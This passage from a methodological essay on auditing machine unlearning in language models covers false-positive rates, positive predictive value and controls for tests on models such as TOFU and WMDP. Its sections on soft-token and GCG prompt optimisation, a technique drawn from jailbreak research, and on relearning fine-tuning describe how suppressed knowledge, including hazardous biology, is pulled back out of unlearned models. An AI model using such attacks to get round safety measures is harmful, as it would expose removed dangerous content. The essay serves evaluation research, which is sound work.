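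Counting questions is reasonable when the verdict concerns individual records and the auditor makes no claim about other models. But the questions come in groups of 20, one group for each author. If the results for one author always went the same way, the 400 questions would provide only as much information as 20 independent ones, and finding no false alarms would leave an upper bound of about 14% on the false-positive rate. The auditor can account for this grouping by resampling whole authors when computing the uncertainty.

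### How a reported rate ends up too low

All three studies chose each threshold using the same models they used to compute the AUC. This served their main purpose of deciding which unlearned models to include in later experiments. But a false-positive rate measured on those models would tend to be too low, because the threshold was fitted to their chance variation.

Choosing a threshold and measuring its error rates on the same models makes a metric look more accurate than it is. If the scores of 30 positives and 30 negatives were pure noise, no threshold would have a true accuracy above 50%. Yet the threshold that best fit those 60 models would classify about 57% of them correctly on average, and the sensitivity would appear to exceed the false-positive rate by nearly 15 percentage points. The bias shrinks as a metric gets better, but it still matters to someone trying to show a false-positive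 rate of 5%. Setting the threshold on one group of models and counting false alarms on another avoids the bias, as long as all checkpoints from a training run are in the same group.

A published threshold can affect many later verdicts. Lee and colleagues suggest 0.77 on their scale, where 0 means the knowledge is intact and 1 means it is as absent as in a retrained model. They compared eight unlearning methods, using the version of each that did best on other metrics, and six fell below 0.77, including one at 0.739. Those six may well have kept some of the content. But readers can't judge how much weight to give a near miss like 0.739 without knowing what share of clean models also fall below 0.77.

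Easy negatives, such as random strings, also lower the false-positive rate, and a retrained model can be much harder to clear. In *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026), a retrained model answered 77–85% of the forget questions correctly because it could infer some of the answers from the retained data. If an auditor had tested models that knew nothing about the subject and then decided to fail any model that scored above 50%, the test would have raised no false alarms on those models but would have wrongly failed this retrained one.

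The pools in the original study are better than that, but they have gaps. Models trained on wrong answers to the forget questions are probably easy negatives for a metric based on the probability of the right answer, because their training favoured other answers. But they are probably hard negatives for a metric based on word overlap, since a wrong answer can share most of its wording with the right one. A single rate for the whole pool would hide this difference, so it would be better to report a rate for each kind of negative.

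A bigger gap is that none of the 30 negatives had been through an unlearning method. Unlearning can distort a model's outputs in ways that ordinary training does not, and a test might respond to the distortion. To measure how much the method alone changes the score, an auditor could apply the same unlearning method to a retrained model and test the result. Such a model is an imperfect negative, though, because many unlearning methods train on the forget set to suppress it.

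Some metrics also have a built-in advantage. The activation-patching score measures how closely a model matches a retrained reference. If its pool follows the original design, a third of the negatives have the same training data as that reference and differ only in learning rate and training time, so they should be easier to identify as negatives than a never-exposed model from elsewhere. The top metric in the multimodal study, KS-Test, also relies on a retrained reference. But using a reference does not guarantee a high AUC. Lee and colleagues found that CKA, which compares the geometry of a model's internal states with those of a retrained model, had the lowest AUC of all 20 metrics.

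### Several attacks on the same model

Auditors often try several attacks and report the strongest result, which helps them find hidden content but raises the false-positive rate. If *k* independent tests each have a false-positive rate *a*, the chance that at least one flags a clean model is 1 − (1 − *a*)ᵏ. Ten tests at 5% give the 40% mentioned earlier, and all 12 of the original metrics at 5% would give 46%. The same arithmetic applies to random restarts, alternative prompts, and choices of layer or learning rate if the auditor keeps whichever worked best.

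One correction is to make each test stricter. Dividing the 5% equally among ten tests gives each a maximum false-positive rate of 0.5%, which keeps the overall rate at or below 5% whether or not the tests are independent. But showing that a single test's rate is below 0.5% requires 598 clean negatives with no false alarms, and the stricter thresholds will also miss more real positives.

It is usually better to treat the whole set of attacks as one test. The auditor runs all ten on every negative, with the same number of restarts and the same rule for choosing the best result, and counts a negative as flagged if any attack succeeds. If none of 59 negatives is flagged, the auditor can conclude that the overall rate is below 5%. The count already reflects any overlap between attacks that tend to err together. The negatives must get the same effort as the audited model, because spending an hour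 attacking the controls does not measure the false-positive rate of a week-long attack.

### What a positive result is worth

The person reading an audit usually wants to know how likely it is that a model that tests positive still holds the content. This is the positive predictive value. It depends on the prevalence, meaning the share of audited models that really do hold the content:

predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

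The illustrative test with an AUC of 0.95 has a sensitivity of 88% and a false-positive rate of 12%. If auditors apply it to 1,000 models and unlearning failed in 100 of them, the test flags 88 of those 100 and 108 of the 900 clean models. Only 88 of the 196 positives are correct, so the predictive value is 45%. The predictive value would be 88% if unlearning had failed in half of the models. Low prevalence is a particular problem for membership tests, which auditors may run on large numbers of records.

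If an audit raises no false alarms on 30 negatives, its observed predictive value is 100%, but its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 9.5%. At that rate, if the sensitivity is 90% and one model in ten holds the content, only about half of the positives would be correct.

High prevalence causes the opposite problem, because it can make a poor test look good. The invented test from the first section had a sensitivity of 90% and flagged 60% of clean models. If unlearning fails nine times out of ten, 93% of that test's positives will be correct, but flagging every model would be right 90% of the time. When most unlearning methods fail, a high share of correct positives is therefore weak evidence that a test is good.

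Nobody knows the prevalence for a new unlearning method, so it helps to also report the sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate. A positive result multiplies the odds that the content remains by this ratio, so readers can start from their own estimate of how often the method fails. The ratio is 1.5 for the invented test, which changes the odds only slightly, and about 7 for the illustrative one.

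### Why the audit also needs known positives

A test that never flags anything has a specificity of 100% on any number of known negatives, but its results are useless. Dorna and colleagues similarly point out that a metric with a constant value would be perfectly stable but would contain no information about the model.

In the multimodal study, Chen and colleagues tried to recover the content from two internal layers of their reference models. A score of 1 meant no recovery. The model trained on the forget set scored 0.993 and 0.996, and the retrained model scored 0.984 and 0.993. Because the probe found almost nothing in either model, even the one trained on the content, the researchers excluded it from their ranking of metrics. If an auditor had tested only the retrained model, the near-perfect scores would have looked like excellent specificity.

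Sample size matters for sensitivity too. If a test detects the content in all 30 independent known positives, the lower bound on its sensitivity is 90.5%. The positives also need to be hard enough to detect. The paraphrases and biographies in the original study help because a test can't succeed on them by recognizing only exact wording. But those 30 models were not trained to hide the content, so a test that catches all of them could still miss an unlearned model that only suppresses its answers. A closer control is a model that still holds the content but has learned to refuse questions about it.

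## Tests that optimise the input until the answer appears

Tests that optimise the input are sensitive, because if a model still holds a deleted answer, a long enough search will usually find an input that elicits it. But the same search can also find an input that makes a model produce text it has never seen.

The search starts by adding random material to the question and measuring the probability the model gives the deleted answer. The gradient of that probability indicates which small changes to the added material would raise it most. The search makes those changes, measures again, and repeats until the model gives the answer or the budget runs out. The model's weights don't change during the search.

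Soft tokens are easier to optimise than ordinary tokens because the search can adjust each of their numbers by any amount, whereas it can only change an ordinary token by swapping it for another. The standard algorithm for choosing these swaps, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), comes from research on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's refusals.

How much of the answer the auditor supplies through the input depends on the optimisation target. Optimising a separate input for each answer supplies the most, because the auditor then scores the model on the same text that guided the search. The test in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) supplies less because it optimises one suffix for many prompts, using part of the forget set and only the first 16 tokens of each answer. If the model then answers questions that were not used in the search, or continues an answer correctly past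 the 16th token, the search did not supply that text directly.

An auditor can also optimise prompts without using the true answer. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* did this by optimising prompts to force an affirmative reply. These prompts drew out 57% of the Harry Potter responses from the original Llama 2 and 50% from the unlearned version. The prompts are unlikely to have injected the answers, but some of the responses, like the Russian answers, could come from web pages about the novels.

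### Soft tokens on models that never saw the answers

Chen and colleagues ran the soft-token test on TOFU with two of Meta's chat models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. They tested each model as released, a copy trained on TOFU, and seven copies put through different unlearning methods. Whenever 3,000 steps failed to produce the answer, they doubled the number of soft tokens, up to 16. They ran every prompt five times. The table gives the average number of soft tokens needed.

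| Model tested | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Never trained on TOFU | 3.07 | 3.11 |
| Trained on TOFU | 2.95 | 3.21 |
| Unlearned: trained to refuse | 3.40 | 3.33 |
| Unlearned: gradient ascent (training in reverse on the forget set) | 3.34 | 3.21 |
| Unlearned: gradient difference (the same, plus normal training on the retain set) | 3.06 | 3.11 |
| Unlearned: knowledge distillation | 3.08 | 3.12 |
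| Unlearned: negative preference optimisation (NPO) | 3.11 | 3.12 |
| Unlearned: NPO with gradient difference | 3.15 | 3.16 |
| Unlearned: NPO with knowledge distillation | 3.23 | 3.24 |

If a positive result means that the search can make the model give the answer, this test has a specificity of zero. It got every answer from every model, including the released Llama-2, which is older than the benchmark. With 10,000 search steps, one or two soft tokens were always enough.

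A more careful auditor would compare how much effort it takes to draw out the answers. Chen and colleagues did this, counting unlearning as effective if the answers were harder to draw out afterwards than before. They compared every pair of models with a *t*-test and found no significant difference in the number of soft tokens needed. The never-trained model needed about as many as the rest, and on Llama-3 it needed slightly fewer than the model trained on the answers. If the seven unlearning methods do not work, that could explain why the trained and unlearned models had similar numbers, but it would not explain the never-trained model's result.

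A non-significant difference does not prove that the models are equal, and the measurements here vary widely, with standard deviations of 3.1 to 4.0, about as large as the averages. The lowest *p*-value, 0.509, is for the 0.45-token gap between the Llama-2 trained to refuse and the one trained on TOFU. Together with the reported standard deviations, that *p*-value implies only about 47 measurements per model. On that basis, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −0.9 to 1.8 soft tokens. For the never-trained Llama-2 against the trained one, it runs from about −1.2 to 1.5, so the never-trained model could need about 50% more soft tokens.

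With spreads like these, an auditor would need nearly 700 independent measurements per model for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of half a token. Comparing the models prompt by prompt would probably take fewer, since some prompts are much harder than others and the *t*-test ignored the pairing. To show that two models are equivalent, the auditor would have to set the largest gap that doesn't matter and show that the whole confidence interval lies within it. None of these changes would fix the simpler test, because its failure on the never-trained model does not depend on any average.

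The same researchers also trained a classifier to distinguish soft tokens optimised on the never-trained models from those optimised on the trained ones. It could fit its training examples, but its results on the unlearned models were inconclusive.

The Harry Potter experiment is weaker evidence of false alarms because it includes no model known never to have learned the content. The unlearned Llama 2 needed between 4.1 and 6.5 soft tokens on average, depending on the prompt format, and Llama-3 needed 5.6, but Llama-3 has almost certainly seen a lot of text about Harry Potter. The comparison leaves out the original Llama 2 because it had written some of the test questions. In the chat format, rewording the prompts was enough to make the unlearned model reveal all the supposedly removed information, so a test needing much less compute had already found a real failure in that case.

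### Why random strings are such a strong control

A model might guess much of the wording of TOFU answers, because they are ordinary English sentences. Chen and colleagues ruled this out with their random strings, drawing each character from 94 printable ones and giving the model only the soft tokens. One soft token was enough to produce 150 characters, and ten produced more than 400. They succeeded with all five strings at each length, though some runs stalled and needed a restart. They stopped at 400 characters because of the computing time, so the limit is probably higher.

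A random character from this set carries about 6.6 bits of information, and a string of 400 carries about 2,600 bits. The model cannot predict the characters, so all 2,600 bits must come from the optimised input. A single soft token for a model of this size consists of 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits, far more than the string requires.

Chen and colleagues compare the test to prompt tuning, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a few soft tokens and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The soft-token test is an extreme case because it trains a new prompt for every answer, and a prompt trained to produce one sentence will naturally produce it. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, repeats the comparison and the conclusion that such tests cannot reliably audit unlearning.

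Research on text compression independently supports this. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) measured how much text one optimised vector can make a model reproduce. They used out-of-copyright books that the models had probably trained on, fan fiction posted after October 2024, and random words. The table gives the longest text, in tokens, for which the model predicted at least 99% of the tokens correctly.

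| Text | Pythia-1.4B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books, probably in the training data | 160 | 512 | 1,568 |
| Fan fiction newer than the models | 192 | 512 | 1,568 |
| Random words | 139 | 316 | 792 |

Training on the books gave the models no visible advantage. Pythia is the clearest case, because its published training data includes the collection of books, yet it did no better on them than on the fan fiction. In related experiments, *Memory Tokens* (2025) reports reconstructing arbitrary English and Spanish text exactly from one learned vector. Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025), in *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, used two learned vectors to generate hundreds of accurate tokens in a single pass through the model.

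Kuratov and colleagues also found that a model can reproduce a text from one vector if the text's total unpredictability, measured in bits, is below a limit that depends on the model. For Llama-3.1-8B, the limit averages between 4,500 and 4,900 bits for all three kinds of text. Memorised text is more predictable, so it should use less of the limit, and in principle a test could detect that. But the figures for books imply about three bits per token, so a 50-token answer would contain only about 150 bits and fit easily whether or not the model has memorised it. The number of soft tokens that a search needs for a TOFU answer therefore probably depends more on how long the search runs than on what the model knows. The drop from about three soft tokens to one or two after 10,000 steps fits this explanation.

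### Can a 100-token prefix contain the answers?

Ordinary tokens hold much less information than soft ones. A token from a vocabulary of 32,000 carries about 15 bits, so a prefix of 100 tokens carries about 1,500. Feng and colleagues argue that even 1,500 bits may be enough to make an audit unreliable.

Feng and colleagues use the example of Enhanced GCG, which Łucki and colleagues introduced in 2024. It optimises a single 100-token prefix on fewer than ten questions, and the auditor then puts that prefix in front of every question in the test. On the biology part of WMDP, this raised an unlearned model's score from about 30% to nearly 55%. The test has just under 1,300 questions with four options each, so specifying one answer takes two bits. Feng and colleagues multiply 1,300 questions by 2 bits and by the 0.55 accuracy to get 1,430 bits, slightly less than the prefix can hold. They conclude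 that the prefix itself may contain enough information to produce the right answers.

The real requirement is much lower. Their estimate stores 55% of the answers exactly and gives no credit for lucky guesses on the rest. Rate-distortion theory, the mathematics of storing information with a tolerated number of errors, gives the minimum for an accuracy of 55%:

bits per question = 2 − H(0.45) − 0.45 × log₂ 3 ≈ 0.29

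The 2 is the uncertainty, in bits, about an answer before reading the prefix, if the four options are equally likely. The other two terms are the uncertainty that remains with a guess that is wrong 45% of the time. H(0.45), about 0.99 bits, covers whether the guess is wrong, and the last term covers which of the other three options is right if it is. For 1,300 questions the total is about 380 bits, or 26 tokens. A 100-token prefix could therefore hold almost four times the necessary information, so the argument about capacity is stronger than its authors realised.

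But capacity only limits what a prefix could contain. The search used fewer than ten questions, whose answers amount to less than 20 bits, and had no access to the other questions or their answers, so it could not have stored those answers in the prefix. One possible leak is that Enhanced GCG also pushes the unlearned model's internal states towards those of the original model, which can answer the questions. That gives the search more information about the few questions it works on, but it is hard to see how it could supply the answers to 1,300 others.

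A prefix could raise the score more simply, by changing how the model chooses between options. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option scores 46% on this test. A prefix that pushed a model towards longer options would need only a few bits and contain no biology, so limiting the number of bits in a prefix would not prevent this kind of false alarm. Nobody has shown that Enhanced GCG works like this, although most of its gain disappeared when Feng and colleagues scored open-ended answers instead of letters.

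In a follow-up experiment, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the biology questions until it overfitted to them, then used seven of the questions to optimise a prefix on that model. Adding the prefix to the questions raised the accuracy of the ordinary version of the model from 39.9% to 53.8%, or about 180 more correct answers.

This shows that an optimised prefix can greatly raise the score of a model that hasn't undergone unlearning. An auditor therefore can't take a similar gain in an unlearned model as proof that unlearning had hidden the knowledge. The researchers also take the result as evidence that the prefix injects knowledge of the forget set. That is possible, since the overfitted model held all the answers. But the ordinary model already scored well above the 25% expected from guessing, so it is not a known negative. The prefix may have helped it use biology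 it knew, or improved its handling of multiple-choice questions.

Two more prefixes would help to separate these explanations. The first would be optimised on the ordinary model, using the same seven questions. If it gave a similar gain, the overfitted model's answers would not be needed to explain the result. The second would be optimised on a model overfitted to deliberately wrong answers. If it moved the ordinary model towards the same wrong answers on questions outside the seven, it would have to contain information about those answers.

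O'Brien and colleagues came closer to a proper control when they attacked their filtered models, which were trained on data with most of the text on biological threats removed. They used two versions of the questions. The first was multiple choice and left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The second scored each answer separately, without showing the options together. Before any attack, the model with the strictest filter scored 35% on the first version and 24% on the second, compared with 43% and 36% for the unfiltered model.

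An optimised prefix recovered little from the filtered models, especially on the version of the test without visible options. This is good evidence that such a test can have reasonable specificity if the scoring is right. The researchers also optimised changes to the models' internal states, using 32 held-out questions. These changes were "surprisingly effective" on multiple choice, but not on the version without visible options. The researchers suspect the models had picked up general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. An auditor who used only multiple choice would probably have reported that the models had knowledge the filter had in fact kept out.

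### The compression ratio as a partial remedy

*Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* offers a way to allow for what the prompt supplies. Instead of asking whether any prompt can produce a text, it asks how short the prompt can be:

compression ratio = tokens in the target text / tokens in the shortest prompt that produces it

The researchers count a text as memorised if the ratio is above 1. A prompt that contains the text is at least as long as the text, so its ratio cannot exceed 1. The measure applies only to ordinary tokens, because one soft token can hold a whole page.

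They tested the measure on four models from the Pythia family. For 100 random strings of 3 to 17 tokens, they never found a prompt that was shorter than the string it produced. Simple counting almost guarantees this result. If the vocabulary has V tokens, there are about V times as many strings of a given length as there are shorter prompts. When a model always gives its most probable output, each prompt produces only one string. So no model could reproduce more than about one random string in V from a shorter prompt, and V is about 50,000 for Pythia. Random strings therefore barely test the compression ratio's specificity, although they are a severe test for soft tokens.

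Ordinary prose is a better check because it is easier to compress. The figures from Kuratov and colleagues imply that a book contains about five bits per token for Pythia-1.4B, while a prompt token can carry more than 15. In theory, one prompt token could therefore carry enough information for about three tokens of unseen prose. But when the search was tested on sentences from Associated Press articles published after the models' training, it never found a prompt shorter than the sentence itself.

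That result is encouraging, but it depends on the search as well as the model. The search finds a prompt that works, but a shorter one may exist. A better algorithm might find prompts short enough for unseen sentences to pass the threshold of 1, so anyone who adopts a stronger search has to measure the false-positive rate again.

The researchers also had ChatGPT reword 100 famous quotations and tested both versions on Pythia-1.4B. The measure flagged 47% of the originals and 11% of the paraphrases, though with a sample of 100, the true rate for paraphrases could be as high as about 18%. The researchers reasonably take the drop as a sign that the measure detects exact wording. But if the claim is that the model memorised the exact text, the 11 flagged paraphrases are false alarms unless the new wording was also in the training data. Some of them may be correct if the claim is that the model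 knows the quotation.

As one answer, the researchers suggest a stricter threshold, the ratio that an ordinary text-compression program achieves on the same text. Far fewer texts then count as memorised. They also exclude outputs that follow a rule, such as the numbers from 1 to 1,000, because a model can produce these from a very short prompt without having memorised them.

Feng and colleagues recommend the measure as a strict test. They argue that a positive result strongly suggests that the information is present, while a negative one is inconclusive. This is reasonable for long passages with nothing else in the prompt, but less safe for short answers to a question, because the question narrows down the answer and the question's tokens do not count towards the length of the optimised prompt. When they applied the measure to open-ended biology answers, the median ratio was 2.50 for the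 original model and still 1.25 and 1.58 for two unlearned ones. Without the same figure for a model that never learned the biology, nobody can tell how much of the 1.25 reflects retained knowledge.

*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) includes the missing comparison with a model that never trained on the content. Its method stores what a model learns from each source in a separate group of neurons, which the developer can switch off later. The researchers trained a one-billion-parameter model on web text and the seven Harry Potter books, and a second model of the same size on the web text alone. They then used GCG to search for short prompts that would produce passages from the books. With the Harry Potter neurons switched off, the first model's compression ratios were comparable to the second's. GCG may raise both models' ratios even without any knowledge of the books, so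 similar ratios are good evidence of removal even if neither is zero.

### Running the test with controls

With these controls, an optimised-input test provides usable evidence. Most of the extra work is running the same search on more models and targets.

1. Write down an injection budget before starting. Feng and colleagues propose disclosing how much information the test may add and holding every attack to that limit. For ordinary tokens, an upper limit is the number of tokens multiplied by the bits per token. For soft tokens, a measured capacity like the one from Kuratov and colleagues is more realistic than the raw size of the vector. The budget should also state how many answers the search uses, how many steps and restarts it gets, and whether it draws on the original model.

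2. Run the search on the original model and on a never-exposed model first, with the same budget. If the results for the two overlap as much as they do in the soft-token study, the test cannot judge the unlearned model and the auditor should stop there. The search has to start afresh on the never-exposed model. An input optimised on one model often fails on another, so trying the finished prompt on the control would make the test look too specific.

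3. Add random and invented targets of the same length as the real ones. If the search produces random strings as readily as the deleted answers, its successes on the deleted answers mean nothing. If it fails on random strings, the invented answers become the important check, and they should be about as hard to guess as the real ones.

4. Score only questions that the search did not use. For TOFU this means keeping whole authors out of the search, because questions about one author share facts. Held-out questions prevent the prefix from carrying their answers directly, but not from improving the model's guessing, so the never-exposed model has to answer them too.

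5. Compare the models target by target, and decide in advance how large a difference would count. For the compression ratio, the negatives are the expensive part. On small models, a search takes a few minutes for a text that compresses well and up to about ten hours for one that needs a very long prompt. An auditor who only needs to know whether the ratio is above 1 can limit the search to prompts shorter than the target.

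## Tests that fine-tune the model to see whether content returns

A relearning test compares how quickly a model regains a fact with how quickly it would learn that fact from scratch. Learning from scratch usually takes many examples, but very little training may restore a fact that unlearning has only hidden. Auditors therefore treat a quick return as a sign that the content never left the weights. Because fine-tuning can change every weight in the model, Feng and colleagues regard it as an upper limit on what prompts and other attacks can extract.

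A model that never held the content can still score higher after fine-tuning. The training may have taught it the content, taught it how to answer this kind of question, or repaired general damage from the unlearning method.

### Four hundred answers from five examples

In the best-known relearning result, these other causes can explain only part of the gain. Łucki and colleagues used RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) to remove the biology in WMDP from a model. RMU scrambles a model's internal states when it reads text on the unwanted topic. As Feng and colleagues report the result, the unlearned model answered 29.9% of the questions correctly, close to the 25% expected from guessing. After fine-tuning on five examples from the retain set, it answered 62.4% correctly, compared with 64.4% for the original model.

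The benchmark has 1,273 biology questions, so the gain is about 414 correct answers. Five examples from the data that the model was supposed to keep can't contain 414 answers, so the fine-tuning did not teach the content.

Fine-tuning may have restored some skill at taking tests. The strictest filtered model that O'Brien and colleagues trained had seen very little text on the topic, yet it answered 39.9% of the same questions correctly, partly because the wording of the options often gives the answer away. A model that had lost all the biology but could still use such clues might score about the same. So roughly ten of the 32.5 points could be recovered skill, and the remaining 20 or more probably came from retained knowledge. This estimate is rough because the two experiments used different models, and a model that is better at guessing would get more from the clues. When O'Brien and colleagues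 showed three much larger models only the options, they scored 50% to 55%, which is still well below 62.4%.

### Training that teaches the test

The other explanations are more plausible when the training examples resemble the test. Feng and colleagues turned TOFU into 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten for each invented author, and fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Training was short, about 35 steps for 100 questions and 160 for 500. Although Phi-1.5 predates TOFU, its accuracy on held-out questions rose significantly. An auditor who saw this in an unlearned model would probably report that deleted facts had come back.

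Feng and colleagues blame spurious correlations between TOFU's fictional authors, whose biographies are supposed to be independent, but they do not identify the correlations. GPT-4 wrote all the biographies and may have favoured certain kinds of answer. Alternatively, Phi-1.5 may simply have got better at answering multiple-choice questions.

The gain may also have come from an ordinary leak between the training and test questions. The paper treats the questions as being about different people, but it does not say whether the researchers kept all questions about each test author out of training. If they drew 500 questions at random, about 94% of the authors would have had at least one question in the training set. Either way, a model that had never seen TOFU gave a positive result, though it is unclear how much of the gain would remain with a stricter split.

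An auditor can measure the effect of format alone by fine-tuning the model on multiple-choice questions about other subjects. O'Brien and colleagues did this because they worried that their filter had removed so many biology questions that the filtered models had too little training on the format. They fine-tuned a filtered and an unfiltered model on 98,764 general-knowledge questions, after screening out any that contained the relevant biology. They then tested the models on the 868 WMDP questions that are hardest to guess from the options alone.

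| Model | Before format training | After format training |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.6% | 45.6% |
| Filtered | 33.9% | 35.8% |

Both models gained about two points, or 17 questions, which is little more than the sampling error of a single score. The gap between them stayed at almost ten points, so unfamiliarity with the format does not explain the filtered model's lower score. However, both models had already been trained extensively on the format. The last phase of their original training included more than 28 million documents from Flan, a collection of instructions and exercises with many kinds of multiple-choice question. A model without that training could gain much more, and Phi-1.5 may be an example.

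O'Brien and colleagues also found a false alarm by accident, while testing whether teaching a model false biology would make it harder for an attacker to teach it the truth. They had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the WMDP biology papers in two ways. One version contained errors that a non-expert would miss, and the other replaced the dangerous material with scrambled school-level cell biology. When they mixed these texts into the last phase of training, the filtered models' scores on the hazardous-biology questions often went up.

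False statements should not teach a model correct answers. The researchers suspect that the texts made the models more attuned to biological concepts, which helped them exploit clues in the questions. The texts may also have kept some true background, because Claude was told to leave common knowledge unchanged in the subtler version. In either case, training on the right topic can raise a score without supplying the tested facts. As a control, an auditor could fine-tune one copy of the model on the real text and another on a falsified version. If both copies improve equally, the gain is not evidence of hidden knowledge.

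### Damage and repair

Unlearning methods often harm abilities they are supposed to leave alone, and fine-tuning can undo the harm. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, ran the same relearning test on models with very different amounts of damage. They fine-tuned each unlearned model for five passes (about 65 steps) over 50 documents from the WMDP forget text.

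The table shows some of their results for Llama-3.1-8B. Forget accuracy is the average over the biology and computer-security questions, on which the original model scored 57.0%. General accuracy is measured on exam questions in other subjects, on which it scored 65.7%. The last column is the accuracy the model regained divided by the accuracy it had lost.

| Unlearning method | Forget accuracy, before → after relearning | General accuracy, before → after relearning | Share of the loss regained |
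|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.4% → 56.8% | 64.7% → 64.6% | 99% |
| NPO | 40.3% → 56.2% | 62.9% → 64.7% | 95% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 51.7% → 57.6% | 64.1% → 65.7% | 111% |
| Gradient ascent | 25.7% → 25.7% | 26.8% → 28.7% | 0% |
| Gradient difference | 25.7% → 25.8% | 24.0% → 25.7% | less than 1% |

The model unlearned with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer one answer over another, gained only six points of accuracy after fine-tuning. But unlearning had removed only five, so the model recovered all the accuracy it had lost. Auditors who compare methods by points regained will therefore favour those that removed the least.

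For RMU, general repair is an unlikely explanation, because the model's general accuracy was close to the original's and did not improve with fine-tuning. But RMU had apparently made the model worse at biology in general, and fine-tuning reversed that along with the intended forgetting. On a small set of permitted biology questions, accuracy rose from 60% to 77.5%, the same as before unlearning.

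The study provides good but inconclusive evidence that the 50 documents did not teach the answers. Three other methods in the study had almost no effect, so the resulting models still held the content. The same fine-tuning changed those models' forget accuracy by less than one point, although they were getting more than half of the computer-security questions wrong and had plenty left to learn. However, the questions that an intact model gets wrong are probably the hard ones, and a never-exposed model might learn the easier ones faster.

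The two gradient methods left the model scoring close to the level of guessing on every subject, and relearning did not help. An auditor who looked only at the forget questions would see that the content was gone and did not return, but would miss that the model could no longer answer questions on any subject.

A badly damaged model can also give a positive result. On Zephyr-7B, gradient ascent and gradient difference produced models with identical scores on all four sets of biology and security questions, which suggests that both models always chose the same letter. Relearning raised the gradient-ascent model's forget accuracy by 16.5 points, from 24.5% to 41.0%, but raised the gradient-difference model's by only 0.3 points.

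The 16.5-point gain is weak evidence that the content survived gradient ascent, because repairing a damaged model could by itself produce a gain of about that size. The filtered model had hardly any of the hazardous knowledge, yet it scored 39.9%, which is 15 points above guessing. If someone damaged that model until it was only guessing and then repaired it, its biology score could rise by about 15 points. The comparison is approximate, because the Zephyr figure includes computer-security questions and the filtered model's does not.

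Before testing relearning, Dorna and colleagues limit the problem by excluding any unlearned model whose general usefulness fell by more than 20%. This removes badly damaged models but would not remove one with local damage like RMU's. A fuller control is to apply the same unlearning and then the same relearning to a model that never learned the content. Any recovery in that model comes from repairing the damage or from the text used for relearning.

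### Ten thousand steps on models that never learned the topic

*Deep Ignorance* reports the largest relearning experiment on never-exposed models. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to extract key terms from the 24,453 biology papers in the WMDP forget set, which gave a blocklist of 6,178 terms. Their strict filter deleted every training document that contained two or more of the terms. A looser version did the same in the main phase of training, but in the final phase it passed the flagged documents to a small classifier, which kept about half of them in the training data.

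In a test on labelled documents, the blocklist caught 98% of the documents it should have, but between 42% and 56% of its flags were wrong, depending on the test set. The filtered models are therefore very good but not perfect negatives for this topic, and they also missed a lot of ordinary biology in training. Each has 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens, as many as the unfiltered model. Training one took about five days on 128 processors.

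The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the same biology papers, using 305 million tokens and up to 10,000 steps. They ran this attack four times on each model, twice changing all the weights and twice training only a small set of added weights. For comparison, they attacked copies of the unfiltered model that had undergone circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of text on a chosen topic. Those copies had learned the biology before the method suppressed it.

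According to O'Brien and colleagues, earlier safeguards fail within several hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer, whereas the filtered models showed substantial resistance for the full 10,000. The filtered models may still have learned some of the content, since the fine-tuning text was the subject matter itself and the researchers describe models picking it up at different speeds. If an auditor had used this attack as a relearning test and counted any rise as a positive, a filtered model could have failed because it learned biology during the test.

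The difference in speed is still useful. Ataee and Triantafillou used 50 documents, about 0.2% of the number of biology papers in this attack, and 65 steps, less than 1% of the 10,000 used here. That training raised the RMU model's biology score from 32.9% to 69.4%. A model learning the material from scratch would be very unlikely to reach that score so fast, given how slowly the filtered models learned from far more text.

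O'Brien and colleagues also repeated the procedure with Wikipedia articles in place of the biology papers. This is a better relearning test because the articles contained little about the topic. The filtered models' scores on hazardous biology did not change, while circuit breaking quickly failed and the suppressed knowledge returned. The test therefore detected the content in models that held it and raised no false alarm on models that had never learned it. No optimised-input test with soft tokens has done both.

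However, the test included only two filtered models. Neither produced a false alarm, but even if they count as independent, the upper bound on the false-positive rate is still 78%, and repeating the fine-tuning on the same two models does not lower it. The models were also weak by current standards. The unfiltered version scored 52.8% on the full set of biology questions, compared with 72.4% for the similarly sized Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. A more capable model that had never seen the content might learn faster from a given text or make better use of clues in the questions.

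### Keeping the tested facts out of the training set

Fine-tuning on general text, such as Wikipedia articles, does not always bring hidden content back. An auditor can make the test more sensitive by training the model on part of the forget set and asking about the rest. Deeb and Roger proposed this design in 2024, in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*. They trained models on some of the facts they were supposed to have forgotten, then tested them on others that nobody could work out from the first group. With current unlearning methods, this often recovered the other facts.

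The design depends on the two groups being independent. Randomly assigned birth years are ideal because you can't infer one person's year from another's. Facts from a real subject are harder to separate. For example, a paper about one virus may explain a technique that answers a question about another. In TOFU, splitting the questions by author keeps related facts in the same group, but the biographies would still share patterns from GPT-4, which generated them.

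Making the two groups of facts independent also doesn't remove the effect of practising the format. A model that has never seen the content will score higher on the second group if training on the first makes it better at multiple choice. The split therefore makes it unlikely that the test has taught the answers, but a never-exposed model is still needed to measure how much practice raises the score. If the birth years are random and the wording contains no clues, that model should stay at the level of guessing however long it trains on the other facts. A score above that level means that information about the answers has leaked.

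### Comparing recovery with that of a retrained model

When the auditor trains on the same forget examples that the test asks about, every model will improve. The evidence then lies in how much faster the unlearned model improves than one that is learning the examples for the first time. Dorna and colleagues measure this with a ratio:

recovery ratio = (retrained model's gain) / (unlearned model's gain), with a maximum of 1

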